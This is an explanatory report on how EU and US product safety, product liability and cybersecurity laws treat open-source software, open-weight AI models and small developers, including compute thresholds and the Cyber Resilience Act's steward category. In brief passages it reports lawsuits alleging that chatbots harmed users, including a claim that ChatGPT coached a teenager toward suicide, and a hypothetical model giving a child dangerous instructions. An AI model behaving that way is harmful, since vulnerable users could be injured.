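# Open-source exemptions and developer-size thresholds in AI regulation and product safety law

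## How safety laws decide which products and makers to cover

Open-source exemptions and size thresholds exclude some products and makers from a safety law. An open-source exemption covers people who publish their work for anyone to use, study, change and share. A size threshold exempts products or makers that fall below a set level on some measure, such as a company's annual revenue or the amount of computing used to train an AI model. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains both. California's and New York's laws on the most capable AI models include size thresholds.

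Before legislators regulated AI, laws on ordinary consumer goods had to distinguish companies from people who make or sell things privately. Much of the vocabulary of the AI rules comes from those laws.

### Safety law and liability law

Product safety law gives makers duties before and after a sale, which public authorities enforce. A broad example is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 on general product safety* (2023), which covers consumer product risks that no more specific EU law addresses. Its central rule is that businesses may supply only safe products. A safe product can still carry some risk, so a kitchen knife passes if its dangers are no greater than its use requires.

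Under EU general product safety law, a manufacturer must analyse a product's risks and write technical documentation before the product goes on sale, and must keep the documentation for ten years. A manufacturer with reason to think a product on the market is dangerous must correct, withdraw or recall it, warn consumers and tell the authorities. It must also report accidents that kill or seriously harm someone. National authorities check products on the market, and member states can fine businesses that break the rules, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025). The Commission counts apps and chatbots as products under this law. US federal law imposes a comparable duty on manufacturers of goods covered by a consumer product safety rule, who must certify, based on tests, that the goods comply (*Product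 certification and labeling*, govinfo).

Product liability law lets an injured person sue the maker for compensation. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Liability is "without fault", so the claimant must prove the damage, the defect and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the directive, *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive governs earlier products.

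An exemption from a safety duty can also affect a product liability claim. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement, the court presumes that it was defective, and the maker has to rebut the presumption. If an exemption meant that the requirement did not apply, the claimant has to prove the defect without that presumption.

### Why both branches apply to business

The EU's liability directive and safety regulation both cover products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the customer pays. The directive therefore covers a product that a company gives away in a sponsorship campaign. The regulation does not cover sales purely between consumers, such as a parent selling an old pram to another parent.

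In the United States, the classic statement of the business condition is section 402A of the American Law Institute's *Products Liability* rules of 1964. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of the law many courts follow. Section 402A makes a seller liable for a dangerously defective product even if the seller took "all possible care", but only if the seller is "engaged in the business of selling such a product". The Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* has since replaced that section and also covers commercial sellers and distributors.

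The usual reason for the business condition is that businesses are best able to bear the cost of injuries. The severity of the harm can't explain it, because a faulty kettle burns just as badly when it comes from a neighbour. US states adopted strict liability from the mid-1960s under the influence of a theory called enterprise liability, according to the legal scholar Robert Pushaw in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. Under this theory, manufacturers and sellers should pay for the injuries their products cause, so that the risk is shared fairly and the public is better protected. A company can include the expected cost of accidents in its prices, which spreads the cost over all its customers and gives the company a motive to prevent accidents. The preamble to the EU directive contains a similar argument about the fair division of risk, along with the point that manufacturers know far more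 than injured people do about how a product works.

These reasons apply poorly to a hobbyist who gives a product away, because the hobbyist has no price to raise and probably no insurance. They apply much better to a company that gives a product away to help its business, which is why neither EU law bases coverage on whether the maker charges for the product.

### Four ways to leave someone out

A legislature can exempt products that are supplied non-commercially, or products whose licence lets everyone use and change them. It can also base coverage on the size of the maker or on some property of the product itself.

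The EU safety regulation decides what it covers largely by the properties of the product. It excludes food, antiques and goods that the seller has clearly marked as needing repair before use. Antiques are excluded because buyers cannot reasonably expect them to meet modern safety standards. The maker's size matters little. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duties apply to businesses of every size, except that micro and small enterprises are in principle exempt from certain duties of online marketplaces. A small firm loses that exemption if the authorities have designated its platform as a very large one. A firm with few staff can have an enormous audience, so its headcount can be a bad guide to how many people it could harm.

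Volunteers write so much open-source software that its licensing is easily confused with whether it is supplied commercially. EU legislators have combined these two criteria in different ways. The second article in the *Open Source and AI* series by the French consultancy inno3 compares three EU laws and finds that their exemptions differ. The exemption in the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products, depends on whether there is commercial activity. The AI Act's depends on the licence and on what the developer publishes, and the liability directive's depends on whether the software is provided free of charge. The same developer can therefore be exempt under one of these laws and subject to another.

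Each criterion has a limitation. A product's licence shows what users may do with it, but not how wealthy its maker is. A size limit spares small firms compliance costs regardless of what they make. Only a property of the product can directly reflect the hazard, and only if the legislature chooses the right one.

### Exemptions and procedural relief

An exemption removes a duty altogether. Procedural relief leaves the safety requirement in place and makes it easier to show compliance.

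If a man sells an old wooden stool from his kitchen to a neighbour, the EU safety regulation does not apply. He does not have to carry out a risk analysis, and no authority can order a recall under the regulation. A woman who makes and sells stools in a one-person workshop is a manufacturer, and her stools must be as safe as those from a large factory. But the Commission's guidelines allow technical documentation in proportion to the product's complexity and risks, and they include a template. Her file might be a page or two on stability, splinters and varnish, while the maker of a motorised treadmill would need far more. Any manufacturer may use the template, though small makers of simple goods probably benefit most.

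### Open-source software and open-weight models

A law that exempts products based on their licence needs to define "open". For software, the definition is fairly settled. The European Commission's *Overview of EU legislation on free and open source software* (2024) compares the definitions in recent EU laws, and two elements recur: the developer openly shares the source code, which is the text programmers write and edit, and the licence lets users run, change and redistribute the software. The Interoperable Europe Act, one of these laws, adds that the licence must permit reuse, modification and redistribution for all uses. Under that wording, a licence that forbids some uses is not open source, even if anybody can read the code.

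AI models fit this scheme awkwardly because nobody writes their most important part by hand. A developer begins with an architecture, the layout of the calculations, and a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds examples through the model, measures the error in the output and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce it. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Producing them requires training data and the code to prepare that data and carry out the training. Using them requires inference code, the software that runs the model. A licence sets out what other people may do with whatever the developer has released.

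An open-weight model is one whose weights, a long list of numbers, anyone can download. Users can run the model on private machines without the developer's permission for each use, and can fine-tune it (train it a little further on new examples). But they cannot tell from the weights which data the developer used or how it filtered the data, and they cannot rebuild the model from the weights.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* in 2024. It starts from four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. To exercise these freedoms in practice, users need the system in the form best suited to modification, which for ordinary software is the source code. The definition explains that modifying an AI system takes more,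 including the software used to build the data set and to train the model. The table compares the definition with a release of weights alone.

| Part | Weights-only release | Open Source Initiative's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Public, on approved terms |
| Code that runs the model | Often public | Public, under an approved licence |
| Code for training and data preparation | Private | Public and complete |
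| Training data | Little or no information | Enough information for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system |
| Permitted uses | Whatever the developer's licence allows | Any purpose |

The definition does not require developers to publish all their training data, some of which, such as medical records, may be illegal to share. Developers must still describe such data in full, including where it came from and how they selected it, and list where others can obtain the training data that is public or for sale. Under the Initiative's terms, even a developer who calls only the weights "open source" must provide the code and data information behind them.

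Slides in the OSPO Alliance's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2025) list three downloadable models, Meta's Llama, Mistral's Mixtral and IBM's Granite, as failing this test. They give OLMo, Pythia and Amber, all from research groups, as examples of open-source AI. The licence can also be an obstacle. The first article in inno3's series uses the term "open washing" for developers presenting a model as open while restricting its use, and cites Llama as a case.

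Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* describes a consensus that the key elements are training data, code and parameters. The dispute is over whether a developer must release all of them to call its model open source. Peter Zaitsev, founder of the software company Percona, objected in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* to a "one size fits all" approach and would rather see a spectrum of openness. A spectrum describes real releases better but is less useful to a legislator, who has to decide where on it a duty ends. The Open Source Initiative's definition has no legal force, and the EU AI Act has a separate test for an open licence, which does not require release of the training data.

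### What FLOP measures

The property of an AI model that legislators use most often is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, compares computing to an abacus, which would make compute roughly the number of times the beads move.

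The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10^21 means a one followed by 21 zeros. Each step up in the exponent means ten times as much computing. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second performs 10^21 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A thousand such chips perform 10^24 in the same time. FLOP in this sense means the total number of operations performed, not the speed of the chip.

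Training compute grows with the number of weights in a model and the amount of data it processes during training. Models with more of both have tended to be more capable, so a high total suggests that a model may be near the frontier, the most advanced level at a given time. The developer can also estimate the total before the model is tested, although outsiders often have incomplete information. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in capability if one has better data or a better training method. Sexton calls compute a workable proxy, but argues that legal definitions should be adjustable and rest, where possible, on what models can do.

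### The four triggers in AI law

AI laws and bills use four kinds of threshold. A model crosses a compute threshold if its training took more than a set number of operations, and a training-cost threshold if the computing used in training cost more than a set sum. A developer crosses a revenue threshold if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above a set amount, over one year or several. It crosses a spending threshold if its total spending on AI development exceeds a set sum, regardless of what any single model cost.

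Compute and training cost measure the model, while revenue and total spending measure the company, so thresholds based on one can cover developers that thresholds based on the other exempt. A well-funded start-up with no customers could train an enormous model and stay below any revenue threshold. A supermarket chain with a small chatbot could far exceed the same threshold and be covered, unless the law also set a minimum for the model. Compute and training-cost thresholds can also diverge from each other. As computing gets cheaper, the same sum buys more operations, so a fixed training-cost threshold exempts larger models each year.

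None of the four depends on the licence. An open-weight model reaches a compute threshold at the same number of operations as a closed one, and its developer gets different treatment only if the legislature has written a separate exemption.

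## Liability for defective software: the EU Product Liability Directive and the US commercial seller rule

Product liability law uses none of these thresholds. The European Union's product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies equally to a one-person software firm and a multinational. It exempts open-source software only if the developer is not acting commercially. In the United States, state tort law limits strict liability to commercial sellers, and courts are still deciding whether software counts as a product.

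### Software as a product

It was uncertain whether software counted as a product under the 1985 directive. The new directive includes software in its definition of a product, and the preamble lists operating systems, apps and AI systems as examples. The directive applies whether customers install the software or use it over the internet. A company that provides an AI system is liable in the same way as the manufacturer of a physical product.

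A product is defective if it is less safe than the public can reasonably expect or than the law requires. Normally a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defence fails if the defect comes from software or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A heating controller that was safe when sold can therefore become defective three years later because its manufacturer never fixed a security hole.

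People injured by defective software may not have to explain what went wrong inside the program, which few of them could do. *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), by the European Law Institute, a non-profit that works on European law reform, suggests that courts can judge software by how it behaves, without inspecting the code. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes the defect or link, and the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

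The directive does not compensate purely financial losses, so an investor who loses savings through faulty investment software has no claim under it. Discrimination and privacy breaches do not trigger liability by themselves either. The European Law Institute points out that many typical harms from AI therefore fall outside the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament were split over reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

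### Start date and national laws

The new rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the old directive continues to apply only to products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the day itself. The European Union corrected the wording to "after 8 December" in May 2026.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey published less than four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their laws and that twelve countries had drafts. Seven more had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

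Germany's Bundestag later scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from that week, reported that it had passed the law. The German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). In Austria, consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, but the government had not put a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

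In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a private company and has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Once the national laws are in place, the open-source exclusion should be the same across the EU, because member states may not make the rules stricter or more lenient except where the directive allows it.

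### What the open-source exclusion covers

Article 2(2) of the directive excludes open-source software if its development or supply falls "outside the course of a commercial activity". The directive therefore still applies to open-source software that a business supplies as part of its trade. Closed software that a hobbyist gives away is not excluded, but manufacturers are not liable if they prove that they never placed the product on the market, and only commercial supply counts as doing so. Because this defence would already protect most volunteers who release open-source software, the main benefit of the exclusion for them is probably certainty.

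The preamble, which guides courts in interpreting the articles, sets out when supply is commercial. Contributing code to an open-source project is not commercial supply. Posting the software in a public repository is not either, unless the developer does so in the course of business. Non-profit organisations are in principle outside the directive unless they supply software in the course of business. Supply becomes commercial if the developer charges a price or if users provide personal data in exchange, other than data used only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

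Suppose a student publishes a free, open-source running app that sends crash reports containing users' email addresses. Using those addresses only to fix security holes does not make the supply commercial. If the student starts selling the runners' locations to an advertiser, the directive applies, even though the app is still free and its licence has not changed. The consultancy inno3's summary, that the exclusion depends on whether the software is free of charge, is therefore too simple.

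The directive is less clear about projects that accept donations and about free libraries that a company pays engineers to maintain and also uses itself. It contains no specific test for either case, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act has more detailed tests of commercial activity. Courts will have to decide how far they can rely on that law.

### From a volunteer's library to a burn

Suppose a volunteer writes a library, a reusable piece of code, that converts the signal from a temperature sensor into degrees. She publishes it under an open-source licence and earns nothing from it. A company builds the library into the controller of an electric blanket and sells the blanket. The library misreads one kind of signal, so the controller keeps heating the blanket when it is already hot, and the blanket burns a sleeping man.

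The man can claim against the company because, according to Recital 15 of the directive, a manufacturer that builds non-commercial free software into a commercial product can be liable for defects in that software. He does not have to find the faulty line of code or even know that the library exists. If a court considers the overheating an obvious malfunction in normal use, it will presume the defect.

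The company can't avoid liability by blaming the volunteer, because a manufacturer is responsible for the components it builds into its product. It also can't limit the man's claim through its terms of sale. In most countries that have published their rules, it could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That would be hard to prove for a bug in public code that anyone could have tested.

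The volunteer is not liable to the man or the company under the directive. But the directive leaves national negligence law in place, so a claimant who could prove she was at fault might still have a case.

This arrangement fits the usual reasons for making businesses pay for injuries. The company also chose the library and could have tested it. The man bears the risk that the company goes bankrupt. Member states may, but need not, use or set up compensation schemes for such cases.

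### Small software suppliers

The directive has no size threshold for liability and treats any person or company that develops or makes a product as a manufacturer. Januschewsky, an Austrian communications professional who builds software, argues that the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act for one-person businesses and small firms that make their own software. The directive also abolishes the €500 deductible for property damage, which allows smaller claims.

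Small software suppliers get one concession, which limits claims against them by other businesses. A company that has compensated an injured person can normally recover money from the supplier of the defective component, a right known as recourse. Article 12(2) removes this right if the company waived it by contract and the software supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. Under the EU definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. These figures include partner and linked firms, so a small subsidiary of a large group does not qualify.

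The waiver does not affect the injured person's claim. Suppose the blanket's library came from a four-person firm and the damages are €200,000. The man can claim the whole sum from either business. If the blanket company pays, it bears the loss. If he sues the four-person firm, the firm must pay him in full and then try to recover the money from the blanket company under national law. The firm therefore still needs insurance. It may also lack the bargaining power to get a waiver.

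A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that the German and Slovak drafts left out Article 12(2). The German government said existing contract law made it unnecessary. If so, the provision mainly gives small suppliers certainty that waivers of recourse are valid.

The table shows how the outcome for the burned man depends on where the library came from.

| Source of the library | Developer liable to the man under the directive? | Blanket company liable? |
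|---|---|---|
| Volunteer, free of charge | No | Yes |
| Volunteer, who sold it to the company for €500 | Yes | Yes |
| Small firm with a waiver of recourse | Yes | Yes, and it cannot recover the money from the firm |
| Volunteer's free library, which the man put into a home-made blanket | No | No company is involved |

### Whether model weights are a product

Neither the directive nor the European Law Institute's analysis mentions model weights, so any classification of them has to be based on how the two texts treat similar things. Weights could be mere information, software, or a component of another product.

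A developer could argue that model weights are information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. The preamble gives e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software" as examples. A file of weights is a list of numbers that does nothing until other software runs it. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as consisting of computer code, and weights are not code in the usual sense.

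The case law on information weakens this argument. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. The European Law Institute distinguishes information that a system merely displays from harm caused by the system's own functions. Its example is a recipe for a horseradish poultice that tells people to leave it on for eight hours instead of eight minutes. If a user made the typing error and a platform shows the post unchanged, the platform should have the same protection as a book publisher. If an AI system generates the recipe, the platform is liable as the manufacturer of a defective AI system. Model weights are more like the AI system than the user's post, because they determine what a model does and people don't read them for advice.

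The directive treats digital manufacturing files, such as a design for a 3D printer, as products, even though they, like model weights, do nothing until a machine uses them. That supports treating weights as products too. But a developer could reply that the legislators expressly named manufacturing files and not weights.

Many developers release weights together with the code that runs them. Once installed, the package works as an AI system, which the Directive's preamble lists as software. It also looks like a product rather than a service under four criteria that the European Law Institute tentatively proposes: who chooses the software, who decides when to run it, who enters the inputs and who checks the output. The Institute concludes that a companion chatbot on the provider's own servers is a product because the customer does these things. A model on the customer's own computer is an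 even clearer example of a product.

The classification matters less if a company builds the weights into something it sells. The directive defines a component as any item, "whether tangible or intangible", that becomes part of a product. If a toy company puts an open-weight model into a talking doll and the model gives a child dangerous instructions, the toy company can be liable for the doll, including the model. The model's developer can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a defective component, if it supplied the weights commercially. National rules on causation would determine how much the child's own actions matter.

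Under the EU Directive, model weights inside a commercial product very probably count as a component, and a ready-to-run model from a business probably counts as software. The status of a weights file on its own is unsettled until the Court of Justice rules on it.

The open-source exclusion will not help many large developers. Companies release many of the best-known open-weight models, and a company can be acting commercially even when it supplies a model for free. The preamble also describes open-source software as software whose source code the developer openly shares, and releasing only the weights may not meet that description. A university group that publishes its weights, code and data without any business purpose has a much stronger case for the exclusion.

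Read literally, the Directive could leave the original developer of an open model liable for a stranger's fine-tuning. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. But the original manufacturer's control includes modifications by others that it authorises, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. A court might avoid holding the developer liable by analogy with the preamble's rule on components, under which a manufacturer does not consent to an addition merely by making it technically possible or not prohibiting it.

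### The commercial seller rule in the United States

US tort law has no direct counterpart to Article 2(2) of the EU directive, but section 402A of the American Law Institute's rules already protects most volunteers from strict liability because it applies only to sellers in the business of selling the product. Most states have adopted strict liability in this form, according to the European Law Institute, while the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement, which relies more on negligence, has not gained wide acceptance.

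Under the official commentary on section 402A, an occasional seller, such as someone who once sells a neighbour a jar of jam, is not strictly liable but can still be liable for negligence. A cinema that sells popcorn is in the business of selling it, even if most of its income comes from films.

The volunteer who gives away a sensor library would therefore not be strictly liable in the United States either. If she sold it once for $500, a US court might well treat her as an occasional seller and not hold her strictly liable, but under the EU directive's preamble the price alone would make the supply commercial.

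The 1998 restatement also covers businesses that give products away to promote some other commercial activity. A company that releases model weights for free to attract customers to its paid cloud service could be covered, if weights count as a product.

### Software and AI in US courts

Whether model weights can be a product is unsettled. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible property, and includes other things only if their distribution and use are sufficiently similar to those of tangible property. The European Law Institute finds that courts no longer rule out treating software as a product.

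In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its defects rather than the ideas it expressed. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, before a California court, parents allege that ChatGPT coached their son into suicide.

The European Law Institute also describes a recent Los Angeles verdict, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, in which a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn of the risks. The case was one of the first to go to trial from a group of more than 1,900 lawsuits. But the Institute describes the design finding as "defective and/or negligent", so it may rest on negligence and is weak evidence on whether a platform is a product. A jury verdict also does not bind other courts.

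Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is another obstacle to claims against platforms. It protects online services from liability for what other people post, but federal appeal courts disagree about whether it also covers services' use of algorithms to select posts. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one court held that it did not protect a platform's recommendations because they were the platform's own speech. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), another court refused to treat the algorithm separately from the posts and held that the protection applied. The defence is harder to use for chatbots because they compose their own answers.

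In all of these cases the defendant ran the service itself, so they give little guidance on whether a developer is liable when someone else downloads its model and runs it without the developer's involvement.

### The AI LEAD Act and other bills

Congress could settle the question by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over the harm they cause. In June 2026, the European Law Institute listed the bill as pending in the Senate.

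Members of Congress have since proposed other liability bills. A bill by Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 1 October 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The prospects of Hawley's proposals are doubtful because his call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

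## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: commercial activity and open-source stewards

The EU's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2847, gives makers of connected products security duties before the sale and for years afterwards, whereas the EU's liability directive compensates people after a defective product has harmed them. According to the Act's preamble, many digital products have security holes that their makers fix inconsistently, and buyers lack the information to choose secure products.

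The Act covers hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, a guide by the law firm CMS, gives smart doorbells, connected toys and operating systems as examples. Software has to run on the user's side to be covered. According to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, a phone app therefore falls under the Act, but a web application used only through a browser does not, unless it supports the functions of a covered product.

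### What manufacturers must do

Most duties fall on the manufacturer, the person or company that makes a product, or has it made, and markets it under its own name. The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, design the product to deal with them and write technical documentation. It must also keep a software bill of materials, a list of all the software components in the product. The CE mark then indicates that the product meets the requirements.

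After the sale, the manufacturer must fix vulnerabilities (weaknesses an attacker could exploit) for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time.

Manufacturers of most products can check compliance themselves. Makers of "important" products such as web browsers, password managers and home routers can do so only if they follow a recognised standard or certification scheme. Firewalls need an outside assessment, and a few critical products, such as smartcards, generally need a European certificate. A product's category depends on its core function, not its maker's size. Manufacturers that break the security requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide by a software company.

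Most duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix, as cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains. For severe security incidents, the final report is due within a month. Manufacturers send these reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

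The reporting duty also covers products that were on the market before December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act 24-Hour Reporting Duties Start September 11, 2026* (2026). The duty continues after the support period ends. A company could therefore have to report attacks on an old router that it no longer has to repair.

### When free software counts as commercial

Like the liability directive, the Act applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. The test is narrower for open-source software, which under the Act's preamble is supplied commercially only if the developer makes money from supplying it. A company that gives away a closed app to promote its business can therefore owe the full duties, but avoid most of them for an open-source library that earns it nothing. The exemption thus depends on the licence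 as well as on commercial activity, the condition inno3 describes.

The European Commission approved guidance on these tests on 27 July 2026. The guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably follow it. A briefing from the consultancy Thomas Murray, *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission publishes implementation guidance* (2026), treats the text as settled, but an unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, says that formal adoption must wait until all the translations are ready. The March draft of the Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) contains many worked examples, and the law firm Orrick's summary of the July text, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), describes the same main rules.

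The Act defines open source by the two usual elements, an open licence and openly shared source code. If a company shares the code only with paying customers, the software does not qualify, even under a standard open-source licence.

Responsibility for the software lies with whoever publishes it and has primary control over its development, releases and distribution. People who contribute code to a project that others control have no obligations under the Act for that project. According to the European Commission's March draft, technical permission to change the code directly is not enough to make someone responsible. A bank's engineer could fix bugs in a public software library every week without making the bank the library's manufacturer. Hosting other people's code in an open repository does not by itself count as supplying it commercially.

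The last step is to check whether and how the publisher makes money. The table gives examples from the European Commission's March draft.

| What the publisher does | Commercial supply? |
|---|---|
| Gives away a command-line tool and separately sells optional training and help with installation | No |
| Sells an edition of an open-source operating system that includes technical support | Yes |
| Gives away a VPN app in which users can pay for extra servers | Yes |
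| Gives away a fitness tracker on condition that it can use personal data for targeted advertising | Yes |
| Publishes a tool with a link for voluntary donations | No |
| Publishes source code, but gives ready-to-run versions and guaranteed security fixes only to donors | Yes |
| Adds a feature that a manufacturer paid for, and publishes it for everyone | No |
| As a non-profit, earns money from a free browser through deals with search engines | No |

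The July guidance, as Orrick summarises it, lets developers sell support, training or consultancy as a separate option without turning the free software into a commercial product. Under the March draft, an edition is commercial if customers can get it only by paying, even if a free edition works equally well. The draft also lets individuals sell support together with the software without acting commercially, if the charge only covers their costs, including reasonable living expenses. *Cyber Resilience Act and Open Source Software*, an article by the security software company Greenbone, reads commercial activity more broadly than the July guidance and includes paid support and professional services built around an open-source product in general.

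The preamble and the guidance differ slightly on donations. The preamble lists donations that exceed the cost of the software as a possible sign of commercial activity, but adds that accepting donations without seeking a profit is not commercial. Under the guidance, a donation link does not show an intention to profit, even if donations exceed costs. That changes if a donation works as a price, for example because only donors get security updates. A court could be stricter than the guidance about a project with a large surplus.

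The Act treats non-profits most generously. They can earn money from the software itself, provided their structure ensures that everything left after costs goes to non-profit aims. If such a non-profit and a company offered the same browser and had the same search deals, probably only the company would be a manufacturer, though users of both browsers would face the same security risks.

### What changed after the 2022 proposal

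The Commission's original proposal, from September 2022, already excluded non-commercial open-source software. But its preamble listed paid technical support as a sign of commercial activity, without an exception for developers who only covered their costs. The proposal also had no category between a full manufacturer and someone with no duties.

Open-source organisations objected that volunteers who earned a little from their software might owe the same duties as a device maker, and might stop publishing it. The Python Software Foundation, a non-profit that maintains the Python programming language, feared that it could be liable for companies' products containing Python code, even though it earned nothing from them. In April 2023 a group including the Eclipse Foundation and the Open Source Initiative complained in an open letter that legislators had not consulted the open-source community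 enough.

The final preamble addresses several of these objections. It allows support fees that only recover actual costs, protects contributors and code repositories, and exempts the work of properly structured non-profits. It also provides that funding or code from manufacturers does not by itself make a project commercial, which matters because many volunteer projects depend on companies that use their code.

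The largest change was a new category, the open-source software steward, for organisations that look after open-source projects. Foundations helped revise the Act, according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*. Mike Milinkovich, executive director of the Eclipse Foundation, said they were generally "pleased with the outcome". But most of the detailed tests of monetisation are in the preamble and the guidance, not in the Act's articles, so developers have less certainty than the length of those texts suggests.

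### Open-source software stewards

A steward is a legal person, such as a company or foundation, that systematically gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. An individual cannot be a steward. An organisation cannot be both steward and manufacturer of the same product, but it can be the steward of one product and the manufacturer of another.

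Under the Act's preamble, software is intended for commercial use if manufacturers build it into products they sell and regularly contribute code or money to it, even if its publisher earns nothing from it. Stewards therefore include ordinary companies as well as foundations. In one example in the European Commission's March draft, a company publishes a free library for building user interfaces and uses it in its own paid product. The company is the library's steward and the paid product's manufacturer.

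Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* lists the stewards' duties. A steward must write a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and explains how the project documents and fixes vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with the authorities on request and show them the policy if they give reasons.

Reporting duties depend on what the steward does for the project:

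- A steward that only manages a project's brand, events or donations has no reporting duty.
- A steward that provides servers or other development infrastructure must report severe incidents that affect those systems and the security of the software.
- A steward that also provides engineers must report vulnerabilities in the software once it learns that attackers are exploiting them.

It is unclear when stewards must start reporting, so a cautious steward would report now. Greenbone gives the same date as for manufacturers, 11 September 2026. But stewards' reporting duties come from Article 24, which is not among the provisions that apply before December 2027.

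Stewards do not have to put the software through a conformity assessment or promise a support period, and they are not allowed to use the CE mark. The European Commission confirms that authorities cannot fine them for breaking the Act. The regime relies on cooperation, so it probably makes little difference to a well-run foundation that already has a security policy, but its effect on a negligent steward is harder to predict.

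### Log4j and the companies that use free components

The Log4j flaw, made public in December 2021, shows why legislators did not ignore non-commercial software. Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to record events. A small group of volunteers maintained it within the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit. Attackers could take over many programs by getting them to record a short piece of text, such as a username or a chat message. Log4j treated part of that text as an instruction to fetch code from another computer, and the program then ran the code.

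Thousands of other Java packages depended on Log4j, often through several layers of components. Many companies did not know their products contained it and had to search for it while attackers were already exploiting its flaw. The flaw was unusually severe, but it is common for companies to use open-source components this widely. More than 96% of commercial codebases contain open-source software, according to an OpenLogic report that the Eclipse Foundation cites.

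The Act gives the main responsibility to the companies that sell the finished products. Article 13(5) requires a manufacturer to exercise due diligence on components from others, including free ones whose developers have no duties under the Act. The level of diligence required depends on the risk. The preamble suggests checking for a CE mark, reviewing the history of security updates, searching public databases for known vulnerabilities, or running extra security tests.

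These checks would probably not have caught the Log4j flaw before it became public, because the library was receiving updates and the flaw was not yet listed in any vulnerability database. The duties that apply after the sale would have helped more. A bill of materials makes it quicker to find which products contain a faulty component, and the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities in the whole product throughout the support period, including in code it did not write.

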